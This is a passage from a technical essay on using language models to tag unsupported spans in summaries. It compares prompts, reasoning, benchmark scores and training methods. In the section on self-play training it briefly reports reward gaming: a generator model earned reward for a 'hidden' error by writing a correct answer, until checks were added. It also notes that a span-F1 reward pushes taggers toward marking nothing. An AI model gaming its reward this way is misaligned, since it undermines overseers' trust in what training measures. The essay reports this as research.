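Such detailed guidelines seem to help. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested different prompts for checking 84 short texts that models had written from data, such as weather forecasts and football reports. Llama 3.3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did the checking and were given the data. Without the detailed guidelines, Llama's F1 fell from 0.20 to 0.11 and DeepSeek's from 0.25 to 0.20, and both models marked more spans.

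By contrast, the prompt that Dong and colleagues use for summaries doesn't define a hallucination. They trained their own model on thousands of labelled texts, so it could learn the definition from those, but a model without that training needs the definition in the prompt.

The evidence on including examples in the prompt is mixed. In Kasner and colleagues' test, five examples raised Llama's F1 from 0.20 to 0.25 but lowered DeepSeek's from 0.25 to 0.21. DeepSeek's developers had also found that examples made the model worse. Vakharia and colleagues changed their examples together with other parts of the prompt, so their results don't isolate the effect of the examples. It seems sensible to start with one short example that shows the format, and to add more only if they improve the score on your own documents. At least one of the added examples should be a summary without errors, or the model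 may learn to mark something in every summary.

### Where to put the reasoning

Reasons can improve the tags only if the model writes them before the tags, and a prompt can arrange this in more than one way. Dong and colleagues ask for numbered reasoning steps about the summary, then a JSON list of unsupported spans. This order lets the model consider a passage, decide that the source supports it and leave it out of the list.

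Kasner and colleagues instead put a reason inside each item of the list, before the quoted span. The model has therefore already started to report an error when it writes the reason, and it never has to discuss the passages it accepts. This may be why the reasons made so little difference. Removing them changed F1 from 0.20 to 0.22 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.24 for DeepSeek.

Hegselmann and colleagues' optional reasoning step mixes the two orders. GPT-4 first lists the faulty sentences with their tags, explaining each one after tagging it, and then writes out the whole tagged summary. Each explanation comes too late to affect the tags it follows in the list, but the model can still revise them in the final copy.

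Reasoning about the whole text first can also make tagging less accurate. When Kasner and colleagues prompted Llama for intermediate reasoning, it marked 0.8 spans per text instead of 2.4, and F1 fell to 0.09. Llama tended to leave real errors unmarked whenever its reasoning produced some argument in their favour. DeepSeek, which already reasons before answering, hardly changed, with an F1 of 0.24. An instruction to quote the relevant part of the source might prevent some of this, because it requires evidence instead of arguments.

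The output format can also suppress reasoning by accident. Semin and colleagues found that models sometimes reasoned briefly before their JSON without being asked, and that this could improve the answer. Forcing the whole answer into JSON prevented that reasoning. A prompt that asks for reasoning therefore needs to allow it outside the fixed format.

### A prompt in two versions

The following prompt combines these choices for self-review or cross-review. Nobody has measured how well this exact wording works, so it is a starting point for testing.

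```
Below are a document and a summary of it. Mark every part of the
summary that the document does not support.

Judge by the document alone. A statement is supported if the document contains it in any wording or clearly implies it. Mark unsupported statements even if you know they are true. Ignore anything the summary leaves out.

Copy the summary exactly, including any mistakes, and add these tags:
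<contradicted>...</contradicted>  conflicts with the document
<added>...</added>  has no basis in the document
<unsure>...</unsure>  careful readers could disagree

The model should tag the fewest words that someone would have to change or remove to correct the summary. It should give each error its own tag and tag a repeated error each time it appears. If the source supports the whole summary, the model should add no tags.

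Example of the format:
The tower, <added>which opened in 1889</added>, reopened on
<contradicted>Thursday</contradicted>.

DOCUMENT:
(paste the document here)

SUMMARY:
(paste the summary here)
```

For tags without reasoning, add this at the end:

```
Write only the tagged summary.
```

For reasoning first, add this instead:

```
First go through the summary one statement at a time. For each
statement, quote the part of the document that bears on it, or write
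that there is none. Then decide whether the statement has support.
Write the tagged summary last, after all the reasoning.
```

Everything else stays the same, so any consistent difference in the scores comes from the last instruction. With a reasoning model, the first version is a test without reasoning only if you can switch off the hidden reasoning.

For self-tagging, you can ask the model to write the summary at the point where you would otherwise paste one, and then to continue with either ending. The plain summary has to come before the reasoning and the tagged copy. Otherwise the model could improve the summary while it reasons, and you would no longer be comparing tags on the same text.

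## How accurately language models mark unsupported passages

In a widely used cross-review test, GPT-5 was given the source and found about two thirds of the text that human annotators had labelled as unsupported, but the annotators had accepted three quarters of the text it marked. GPT-5's true accuracy is probably higher, because the annotators missed many errors. Models do better when they only have to decide whether a summary contains any errors.

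### The texts and labels in RAGTruth

The test comes from RAGTruth, for which Niu and colleagues gave six models from 2023 three tasks: answering everyday questions from retrieved passages, describing a restaurant or bar from structured data and customer reviews, and summarising a news article. The models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) wrote 17,790 texts, including 5,658 summaries of 943 articles.

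The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a similar subject. Two of them independently marked the unsupported spans in each text, and a third review followed if their marks differed considerably. They labeled each span as either a conflict with the source or a baseless addition, and as either obvious or subtle. The test set includes 900 summaries of 150 articles, and the remaining summaries are available for training.

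Two weak models, Mistral 7B and the smallest Llama 2, wrote 1,051 of the 1,686 RAGTruth summaries with a labelled error, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together wrote 128. A tagger's score on RAGTruth therefore mainly reflects how well it finds the mistakes of small models from 2023. Current models probably make fewer and subtler mistakes, and the taggers Niu and colleagues tested were worse at finding subtle errors than evident ones.

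### Scores on news summaries

Dong and colleagues bring together the results of many taggers on the test summaries. These are some of them, in per cent and counted over characters:

| Tagger | Type | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | General model | 43.4 | 34.4 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | General model | 33.0 | 65.5 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5 | General model | 24.9 | 68.4 | 36.5 |
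| o3 | General model | 40.7 | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | General model | 45.7 | 51.1 | 48.2 |
| LettuceDetect-Large | Trained tagger | 60.2 | 35.5 | 44.6 |
| SOPO-4B | Trained tagger | 70.1 | 46.2 | 55.7 |
| RL4HS-14B | Trained tagger | 64.2 | 52.3 | 57.6 |

The general models received only a prompt, while the trained taggers had learned from RAGTruth's labelled training texts. LettuceDetect reads the source and the summary together and labels each token as supported or not. SOPO-4B (Dong and colleagues) and RL4HS-14B (Su and colleagues) are language models with further training.

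The OpenAI reasoning models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and o3) find more of the labelled errors than the trained taggers do, but most of their marks are wrong according to the labels. The trained taggers are right about most of the text they mark, but they miss about half or more of the unsupported text.

SOPO-4B has the highest combined score on the three tasks, but RL4HS-14B scores slightly higher on summaries. That gap is too small to mean much. SOPO-4B's combined score was 3.6 points higher than that of a model trained by another method, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 5.8. The uncertainty is probably greater for summaries alone, since they make up only a third of the test.

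GPT-5 scores lower than GPT-5-mini and o3, so a stronger general model isn't always a better tagger by this measure. The missing definition in Dong and colleagues' prompt may partly explain GPT-5's lower score, if the model had to guess how strict the annotators were.

General models have still improved since Niu and colleagues ran the first tests on these summaries. In those tests, GPT-3.5-turbo had a span-F1 of 10.3 and GPT-4-turbo had a span-F1 of 24.1. GPT-4-turbo's recall was already close to GPT-5's, at 65.4 per cent, but its precision was only 14.7 per cent.

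GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better. *Beyond Document Grounding* reports results from July 2026, but for coding agents' answers rather than summaries. The best general model in that test reached a span-F1 of 0.22, compared with 0.60 for a small tagger trained partly on such answers. LettuceDetect-Large reached only 0.17, which suggests that a trained tagger can lose most of its advantage on kinds of text it wasn't trained on.

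Accuracy also depends on the kind of error. Yamada and Arase built a tagger that hides each word of the output, tries to recover it from the source, and marks it as unsupported if it can't do so with confidence. In a manual check of 700 words from summaries and answers, the tagger misjudged 32 of the 41 words in contradictions but only 12 of the 71 in baseless additions. It probably misses a wrong weekday, for example, because the source has another weekday in the same context.

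### What GPT-5's score means for a reader

Suppose GPT-5 tags 10,000 characters of summaries, roughly fifteen summaries of the length in RAGTruth, and 500 of those characters are unsupported. With the precision and recall from the table:

Found = 0.684 × 500 = 342

Missed = 500 − 342 = 158

Marked in total = 342 / 0.249 ≈ 1,370

Wrongly marked ≈ 1,370 − 342 ≈ 1,030

GPT-5 marks three supported characters for every unsupported one it finds. Even so, a reader who checks only the marked text reads about 14 per cent of the total and sees 68 per cent of the labelled errors, whereas checking the same amount at random would reveal about 14 per cent of them. A reader using SOPO-4B would have much less to check, since it would mark 231 unsupported characters and about 100 supported ones, but it would miss another 269 unsupported characters.

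The figure of 1,030 assumes that precision stays the same when the share of unsupported text changes, which is unlikely. In the test summaries, where the share is 2.9 per cent, GPT-5's precision and recall mean that it wrongly marks about 6.2 per cent of the supported text. If this rate and the recall stay fixed instead, the results for 10,000 characters are:

| Unsupported share | Found | Missed | Wrongly marked | Precision |
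|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 342 | 158 | 585 | 37% |
| 2.9% | 198 | 92 | 598 | 25% |
| 1% | 68 | 32 | 610 | 10% |

Precision drops because there are fewer errors to find, while the number of false alarms hardly changes, since nearly all of the text is supported in each case. A tagger that is useful on an error-prone model's summaries can therefore be tiresome on a more accurate model's, even though it tells supported from unsupported text equally well in both.

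### Errors that the annotators missed

All these calculations treat the human labels as correct, so if GPT-5 marked an error that an annotator overlooked, the mark counts as a false alarm.

Later checks suggest that this happened often. When one group re-annotated 408 of RAGTruth's answers and summaries (RAGTruth++), the number of spans marked as unsupported rose from 86 to 865. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revised the labels for almost the whole test set, including the text with "100 passengers and 5 crew". A language model flagged 1,546 texts, or 58 per cent, where it disagreed with the original labels, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. The new labels mark 3.1 times as many spans as the old ones.

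Unsupported generalisations are the largest group of added spans, at 39 per cent. For example, one source describes a country as the easiest place from which to enter another, but the model's text calls it a "common route". Another 25 per cent are mistakes in numbers or logic, and 18 per cent present an inference as a fact. In 8 per cent, the model seems to have relied on its training instead of the source. One text has the common placeholder name "John Doe" where the source names the plaintiff as "Joe Doe".

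Some of these are plain errors, but others depend on how strict the annotator is. A tenfold increase, as in RAGTruth++, probably reflects a stricter standard as well as closer reading. The labels by Yu and colleagues may also over-represent errors that language models notice, since a model chose which texts the researchers reviewed. But when the researchers checked 70 of the texts it hadn't flagged, they found over 98 per cent of those labels accurate.

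LettuceDetect has higher precision and lower recall on the new labels. On the original labels for all three tasks, its two versions had a precision of 59 and 65 per cent and a recall of 52 and 54 per cent. On the labels by Yu and colleagues, which cover the same tasks, LettuceDetect had a precision of 73 per cent and a recall of 29 per cent. On RAGTruth++, its precision was 91 per cent and its recall was 14 per cent. Many of its apparent false alarms were therefore real errors, but it also missed most of the errors that the first annotators had missed. This is probably because it was trained on labels from the same project and so learned to leave such passages unmarked.

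Yu and colleagues did not test GPT-5, so we can only estimate how the new labels would change its precision. In every 10,000 characters of test summaries, GPT-5 marks about 800 and the annotators labelled about 290, with an overlap of about 200. I assume the new labels would raise the 290 to about 900, in line with the increase in spans across the three tasks. GPT-5's precision would then be 77 per cent instead of 25 if it had marked the newly labelled text as often as the old, and 51 per cent if it had marked it half as often. The lower figure seems more realistic to me, because errors that people overlook are probably also harder for a model to find.

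Missing labels can't explain all of the false alarms, because marks that are too long, like GPT-5-mini's in *SHAM-Bench*, lower precision even when the labels are complete. *LEMON* (2026) describes a check of labels that Qwen2.5-32B produced using RAGTruth's instructions. The model's main error was marking too much, especially in answers and restaurant descriptions, and clear misses were rare.

*Enoki* (2026) points out that human annotators, too, often mark a whole phrase when only a word or two is wrong. A tagger that marks only the words that are wrong then loses recall. This may be one reason for the trained taggers' low recall, but it doesn't help explain GPT-5's low precision.

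Better labels can also change which approach scores higher. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini split each text into separate claims, check each claim against overlapping sections of the source, and then check it again against the whole source. This method had a span-F1 of 47.5 on their labels and 40.4 on RAGTruth++, compared with 41.9 and 23.5 for LettuceDetect, a trained tagger. When they simply asked GPT-4o mini for the unsupported spans in RAGTruth++, it scored only 8.1, so it needed the extra steps to beat LettuceDetect.

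No set of labels is likely to be perfect. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), 18 annotators checked sentences against long sources and labelled them. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77 per cent of the time, rising to 89 per cent when two of them agreed.

### Verdicts on whole summaries

A model can detect that a summary contains an error without marking the right words. With the direct prompt on RAGTruth++, GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 72.7 for identifying texts with errors but only 8.1 for marking the spans. On the original labels for summaries, SOPO-4B scored 71.9 for whole summaries and 55.7 for spans, while GPT-4-turbo scored 47.6 and 24.1.

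Part of this difference arises because F1 tends to be higher for larger units, as it was for sentences. The published recall figures are consistent with 204 of the 900 test summaries containing an error. If so, a checker that flagged every summary would have a precision of 23 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of 37, almost exactly GPT-3.5-turbo's score. Marking every character would give a span-F1 of only about 6.

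Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of faulty summaries that the checker flags and the share of sound summaries that it accepts. A checker that flags everything scores 50 per cent, as does one that guesses.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared many checkers in this way in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. With one of their prompts, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 85.1 per cent on RAGTruth's summaries, 80.4 per cent on a collection of summaries by older models, and 81.6 per cent on the meeting summaries in TofuEval, a 2024 collection of dialogue summaries that each focus on one topic.

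TofuEval's results suggested that small trained detectors could match or beat general models. In a comparison by Tamber and colleagues, the best trained detector scored 78.8 per cent on the meeting summaries. GPT-4o scored higher, as did Qwen2.5-72B, at 83.4 per cent. OpenAI's small reasoning model on its high setting, o3-mini-high, scored lower, at 75.6 per cent at most.

On FaithBench, GPT-4o scored only 62.5 per cent with the same prompt. To make FaithBench difficult, Bao and colleagues kept the passages where five automatic detectors disagreed most about ten models' summaries. Some passages were written to mislead models, for example by combining facts about two people in the same profession. In the original test of 660 summaries, twelve detectors had balanced accuracies between 45 and 58 per cent.

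These figures are a poor guide to how well models do on ordinary summaries, because the selection removed the easy cases. It also put the five detectors used for the selection at a disadvantage. But even GPT-4-Turbo, which wasn't one of them and had the best result, reached only 57.7 per cent.

Scores also depend on how borderline cases are treated. Bao and colleagues counted "questionable" summaries as hallucinated and "benign" ones as consistent, and they used the worst label any annotator gave. Tamber and colleagues excluded both groups and used the majority label. GPT-4o scored 56.3 per cent under the first method and 62.5 per cent under the second, with much the same prompt.

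### Showing the judge labelled examples

Tamber and colleagues then gave the judge human-annotated examples, in a method they call FaithJudge. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, so when the judge assessed one, they gave it the other nine with their annotations, which included the marked spans, the related passages in the source and the labels.

o3-mini-high had the best balanced accuracy without examples, at 68.8 per cent, and reached 84.0 per cent with them. With examples, it flagged 322 of the 396 clearly faulty summaries (81 per cent) and accepted 176 of the 203 consistent ones (87 per cent). Borderline cases remained difficult. It flagged 38 of the 67 questionable summaries and 34 of the 84 benign ones.

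The judge got better at finding faulty summaries when it was given more examples. Different models often make similar mistakes when summarizing the same article, so the annotations in the examples may have helped the judge locate errors. The annotations also showed how strict the annotators were.

This works well for ranking new models on a fixed set of articles, which is how Tamber and colleagues use it. It doesn't help with a new document, because nobody has labelled nine summaries of it. The 84 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how well a model would check a summary of a new document.

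### Long sources

The sources in these tests are short. RAGTruth's news articles average between about 370 and 650 words, depending on the collection, and even there the summaries of longer articles contain more errors. *LongNovel* (2026) covers much longer texts, with summaries of passages from Chinese and English novels of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of the 600 test summaries are faulty. These are the balanced accuracies of four models, in per cent:

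| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.8 | 59.8 | 54.7 | 51.7 |

The researchers conclude that accuracy falls as the source gets longer. It does for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and many of the smaller models, but DeepSeek-v4-flash shows no decline. The evidence for GPT-5.2-chat is weak because the two longest lengths have only 100 summaries each. The 95 per cent interval for its accuracy at 100,000 tokens runs from 65 to 82 per cent.

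The researchers created many of the errors by having language models rewrite human summaries to include eight types of mistake: names, numbers, relationships, reversed logic, events, times, causes and invented events. This gives a balanced mix, but inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Other summaries contain errors that models made on their own. Language models supplied the first labels for these, and two people then checked 204 of the test summaries.

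The researchers also found that some models misread the source or the summary. Others treated a paraphrase or a missing minor detail as an error, or failed to recognize that a general statement summed up a series of actions and conversations. Sometimes a model reported an error and then offered a correction identical to the original sentence. Most of those sentences were faithful, so a program that asks for a correction with each mark could automatically discard the marks whose corrections change nothing.

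## Tagging with and without step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to reason before it tags barely changes its span-F1 on summaries, but it can change the kind of mistakes it makes. In the closest comparison, the larger of two models marked much less text when it reasoned, and a larger share of its marks were correct. Models trained specifically to reason often score higher, but their training also differs in other ways, so the reasoning may not be the cause. Unless noted, the models below checked text written by other systems and were given the source.

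### One model, two prompts

Su and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, on RAGTruth's summaries. One prompt asked for numbered reasoning steps and then a list of unsupported spans. The other asked only for the list. These are the results in per cent:

| Model | Reasoning | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 28.9 | 14.5 | 19.3 |
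| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 27.4 | 17.1 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No | 28.0 | 36.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | 44.4 | 26.1 | 32.9 |

Gains of 1.7 and 1.4 points could easily be due to chance on a test with about 200 faulty summaries. On RAGTruth's other two tasks, answering questions and describing restaurants, the reasoning prompt lowered F1 for both models. The 14B model's F1, for example, fell from 29.0 to 26.3 on restaurant descriptions.

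The 14B model's precision and recall changed much more than its F1. In 10,000 characters of summaries, of which the annotators labelled about 290 as unsupported, those rates work out as follows:

| Reasoning | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 105 | 270 | 185 |
| Yes | 76 | 95 | 214 |

Reasoning removed about two thirds of the false alarms and more than a quarter of the correct marks. That trade might be acceptable for a newsletter but not for a hospital. In the test by Kasner and colleagues, Llama 3.3 also marked fewer spans when it reasoned first, but its F1 fell by half.

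Reasoning can also lead a model to miss an error. In an example from Su and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B checked a description that said a restaurant offered catering. The model first listed the contents of the source data and wrongly included catering, which appeared only in the description, so it found nothing to mark as unsupported. An instruction to quote the source might have prevented this.

### The best of several attempts

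Su and colleagues found that, with one attempt per text, reasoning gave Qwen2.5-7B no gain across the three tasks. It gave a limited gain to Qwen3-8B, a newer model whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Reasoning helped much more when they ran each model K times on the same text and kept the attempt with the highest span-F1, and its advantage grew as K increased.

But picking the best attempt requires the human labels. Without them, a user who runs a model ten times can't tell which of the ten lists of spans is best.

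The method also favours models whose answers vary. As an invented example, suppose one model has an F1 of 0.3 on every attempt, while another gets a perfect 1 on three attempts in ten and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.3, but the expected best of ten attempts is very different:

Steady model: 0.3

Variable model: 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97

Reasoning probably adds variation, since each attempt can analyze the summary differently. The widening gap therefore doesn't mean a single attempt with reasoning is much better than one without. A user could try keeping only the spans that most attempts agree on, but the best-of-K result doesn't show how well that would work.

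The result matters more for training, where human labels are available and a training method can use them to make good attempts more common.

### Models with general training in reasoning

Alibaba also publishes some Qwen3 models in two variants, an "instruct" model that answers directly and a reasoning model. Dong and colleagues tested both variants at two sizes on RAGTruth's summaries:

| Size | Variant | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
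|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Instruct | 46.6 | 40.7 | 43.4 |
| 4B | Reasoning | 44.0 | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| 30B | Instruct | 37.5 | 33.0 | 35.1 |
| 30B | Reasoning | 43.8 | 50.6 | 46.9 |

The reasoning models do better at both sizes, and unlike with Qwen2.5-14B, the gain comes mainly from recall. But Alibaba trained the variants separately, so they differ in more than whether they reason. The 30B instruct model scores eight points lower than the 4B instruct model, which suggests that much of the gap at 30B comes from that particular model being bad at this task. A larger instruct model, Qwen3-Next-80B, has an F1 of 48.2, higher than either reasoning model.

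The tagging prompt in Dong and colleagues' paper asks for reasoning steps. If the instruct models received it too, the table compares brief reasoning requested by the prompt with the long reasoning that other models were trained to do, and neither group of models tags without reasoning.

General training in reasoning can also fail to help. QwQ-32B, an older reasoning model from Alibaba, had a span-F1 of 19.4 in the test by Su and colleagues, well below Qwen2.5-14B with either prompt. About half of the text it marked was unsupported, but it found only 12 per cent of the unsupported text.

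### Span-F1 as a reward

Developers can also train a model specifically to tag. In supervised training, developers give the model the correct list of spans for each text, and it learns to reproduce that list. RAGTruth contains no written reasoning, so a model trained this way on its labels learns to tag without writing out its reasoning first.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and tags, and software scores only the tags, so nobody has to write examples of the reasoning. Training then makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely, along with whatever reasoning tends to come before good tags.

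Su and colleagues had the model make 16 attempts at each text. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if neither the model nor the annotators had marked anything, and otherwise its span-F1. The training method compares each reward with the others for the same text:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

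This reward turns out to favour marking nothing. On a summary without errors, an empty list earns the full reward. On a faulty summary, the model has to find the right words, and even a good attempt rarely gets a perfect score. The following invented example has four attempts at each of two summaries:

| Summary | Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | Marks nothing (two attempts) | 1 | +1.00 |
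| No errors | Marks something (two attempts) | 0 | −1.00 |
| One error | Marks nothing (two attempts) | 0 | −0.58 |
| One error | Marks the wrong words | 0 | −0.58 |
| One error | Marks roughly the right words | 0.6 | +1.73 |

Averaged over both summaries, marking nothing has an advantage of +0.21 and marking something has −0.21. The model therefore learns to mark less, even though half of the summaries contain an error. Su and colleagues saw this during training, when precision stayed high and recall gradually fell. They had already given texts with and without errors equal weight, so balancing the data did not prevent the fall in recall.

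Lowering the reward for a correct empty list doesn't help either. If it were 0.5 in the example, the standard deviation would also halve, and the advantages would still be +1 and −1. The researchers' class-aware correction instead halves the advantages for error-free texts after the division by the standard deviation. In the example they become +0.5 and −0.5, which nearly removes the bias, since the average advantage is then −0.04 for marking nothing and +0.04 for marking something.

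On real summaries, the correction made little difference to the 7B model's F1, which went from 51.2 to 50.9. Recall rose from 40.9 to 42.3 per cent, but precision fell from 68.7 to 64.4. The clearest benefit was on restaurant descriptions, where F1 rose from 56.3 to 60.4.

### Was it the reasoning or the training?

These are the summary scores for supervised training and for reinforcement learning with the correction:

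| Size | Training | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Supervised, no reasoning | 52.2 | 38.2 | 44.1 |
| 7B | Reinforcement, with reasoning | 64.4 | 42.3 | 50.9 |
| 14B | Supervised, no reasoning | 57.6 | 48.7 | 52.7 |
| 14B | Reinforcement, with reasoning | 64.2 | 52.3 | 57.6 |

Su and colleagues conclude that the learned reasoning is highly beneficial. It may be, but the two kinds of model also differ in their training objective. Reinforcement learning rewarded one kind for span-F1, the measure used in the test, while supervised training taught the other to reproduce the annotators' lists word for word. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with the same reward but no reasoning, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

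Su and colleagues found better evidence that the models learned something general. They trained a 7B model on two of RAGTruth's three tasks and tested it on the third, leaving out each task in turn. It still beat QwQ and the Qwen3 reasoning models, so its skill does not depend entirely on having seen the same kind of text.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always bring such a large gain. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, a supervised 4B model had a span-F1 of 52.3 on summaries. Two versions trained further with reinforcement learning, one of them with the class-aware correction, both had 53.2. The supervised model was better than both at deciding whether a summary contained any error, with an F1 of 73.6 against 69.5 and 70.5.

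### Learning from a teacher's questions

Reinforcement learning also has trouble with difficult texts. If every attempt at a text gets a reward of 0, every advantage is also 0, and the model learns nothing from it. To address this, Dong and colleagues added a teacher during training to produce SOPO-4B.

The teacher is Qwen3-Next-80B, which has access to the human labels. When the student model's tags score below 0.6, the teacher may give a hint. The hint identifies the first faulty step in the student's reasoning, briefly explains the error and includes a question meant to lead the student to the answer without revealing it. The student then tries again, with up to six attempts in total. Each extra attempt reduces the reward, because otherwise the student could learn to fail in order to get a hint. In the final test, the student has one attempt and no teacher.

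The student reached a span-F1 of 63.3 across RAGTruth's three tasks, compared with 60.2 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The questions seem to matter more than the explanations, since the student scored 62.3 with questions alone and 59.5 with explanations alone. When the teacher was allowed to reveal facts from the answer, the student scored 61.7.

Dong and colleagues also tried a simpler method with the same teacher. They gave it the correct spans, had it write reasoning that led to them, and trained the student to copy 10,000 of these examples. That student scored only 50.1. This may be because reasoning written by a model that was given the answer can look convincing without showing how to find it, though the training methods also differ in other ways.

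More reasoning did not mean higher accuracy either. SOPO-4B averaged about 750 tokens per text, while the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 1,250 and was less accurate.

### A trained detector without reasoning

In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained small detectors with and without reasoning. One copy of a model, the generator, writes answers containing errors, and another copy, the detector, tries to catch them. The generator gets a higher reward when the detector catches an error less often, but no reward if the detector never catches it, since an impossible example would be useless for training.

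At first, the generator could earn the reward for a well-hidden error by writing a correct answer, because the detector rightly found no errors in it. The researchers therefore added checks that an answer either misses the known correct answer or introduces names that are not in the source.

The detectors list spans, but Yang and colleagues scored only whether they were right about each text as a whole. These are the F1 scores on RAGTruth's summaries for detectors based on Qwen2.5-7B:

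| Stage | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| First supervised training | 69.9 | 65.8 |
| After one round of self-play | 72.5 | 70.7 |
| After two rounds | not reported | 71.4 |
| After three rounds | not reported | 70.5 |

The detector without reasoning did slightly better after one round than the detector with reasoning did after three. The comparison isn't fair, because the two started from different training data. The detector without reasoning learned directly from RAGTruth's human labels. The detector with reasoning started from a small set of the base model's own explanations, which the researchers kept if their tags covered every labelled span. Further training on RAGTruth's labels, without self-play, brought the reasoning detector to 68.5.

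Still, a developer with plenty of labelled summaries may not need reasoning to get a good detector. Tagging directly also makes the answer much shorter.

### Verdicts on whole summaries

For large models that only receive a prompt, reasoning seems to help more with the verdict on a whole summary than with spans. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 on RAGTruth's 900 test summaries. The counts below follow from their published rates:

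| Model | Reasoning | Faulty summaries flagged, of 204 | Sound summaries flagged, of 696 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 178 | 140 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 163 | 70 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 181 | 152 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 177 | 125 | 70.0 |

With reasoning, GPT-4o made half as many false alarms and missed 15 more faulty summaries. Qwen2.5-14B's tags changed similarly, but its recall fell much more. When DeepSeek-V3.2 checked answers to questions, however, reasoning raised its recall from 67 to 86 per cent and lowered its precision.

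Since at least early 2023, researchers have asked models to reason step by step when checking summaries. Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, asked ChatGPT whether summaries by older systems were consistent with their articles. Asking it to reason step by step raised balanced accuracy on five of six datasets, by between 1.7 and 11 points, and lowered it by 1.6 points on the sixth. The average rose from 69.5 to 74.0 per cent.

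Some of this gain may come from the scoring. Luo and colleagues counted replies such as "mostly consistent" as "inconsistent", and a model that writes out its reasoning has more opportunity to use such phrases. But ChatGPT often gave its verdict before its explanation, even though the prompt asked for the reverse, so the benefit of reasoning first may be larger than the measured gain.

How much reasoning helps also depends on the rest of the procedure. In *Effective Prompt-tuning for Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-generated Japanese Sentences*, Hatakeyama, Shuzo and Maeda had GPT-3.5 correct another model's sentences about details of tourist attractions, such as opening hours and prices. When they used a single prompt to have GPT-3.5 find and correct any error, reasoning raised the share of faulty sentences it corrected from 39 to 61 per cent.

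The researchers also tried a series of prompts in which the model wrote a question about the sentence, answered it from the source, and compared the answer with the sentence. This corrected 60 per cent of the faulty sentences without further reasoning and 49 per cent with it. The prompts already make the model look up the evidence, which may be the most useful part of reasoning. Hatakeyama and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning made the model overlook more errors.

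### Checking without the source

Reasoning makes a much bigger difference when the model has no source. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, started with sentences containing known facts, such as where a musician comes from. A model paraphrased each sentence and then wrote a false version by changing one key term, for example "Scotland" to "Ireland". In a separate request, the same model decided whether each sentence contained misinformation, either immediately or after going through it step by step:

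| Model | Recall without reasoning | Recall with reasoning | Precision without | Precision with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9 | 58.2 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3 | 58.4 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.4 | 68.5 | 84.8 | 89.2 |

Recall more than doubled for the two GPT models, and precision hardly changed. The test is a kind of self-review, but the model made the errors on instruction, so they may not be ones it would make by accident. When Kadotani and colleagues hid the changed term and had the model fill the gap, it produced the same false term only 3.2 per cent of the time, which they note is above the chance rate of 0.8 per cent. The model would therefore rarely have made these particular mistakes unprompted. Its real mistakes could be harder to catch, because whatever led the model to write them may also lead it to accept them.

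Kadotani and colleagues think reasoning helps by drawing out knowledge stored in the model. To answer immediately, the model has to recall where the musician comes from and compare that with the sentence in one go. If it first writes that he is Scottish, that fact is in the text when it gives its verdict. If this explanation is right, reasoning should help less when the prompt includes the source, because the relevant facts are already there.

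Recall was indeed higher for better-known facts. Its rank correlation with Wikipedia page views was 0.57, and GPT-3.5 Turbo caught over 80 per cent of errors in areas such as geography but under 40 per cent in areas such as entertainment. But well-known facts might be easier to check even without reasoning. A better test of the explanation would be whether reasoning helps more with well-known facts than with lesser-known ones.

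A second study fits this explanation. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes *HaluCheck*, a test in which models look for altered facts in encyclopedia passages and answers to questions, again without a source. Five Qwen3 models located and corrected these errors better with reasoning switched on. One passage contained the false claim that Samsung's televisions run webOS. The model caught the error after writing in its reasoning that webOS belongs to LG and that Samsung uses Tizen.

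Web search generally helped these models more than reasoning did, as one would expect if missing facts were the main obstacle. Qiu and colleagues also compared 14 models on Chinese text and found that those that wrote more accurate descriptions were better at locating errors (correlation 0.83). Both results suggest that stored knowledge matters. A more direct test would give a model the search results and compare its performance with and without reasoning, to see whether reasoning then helps less.

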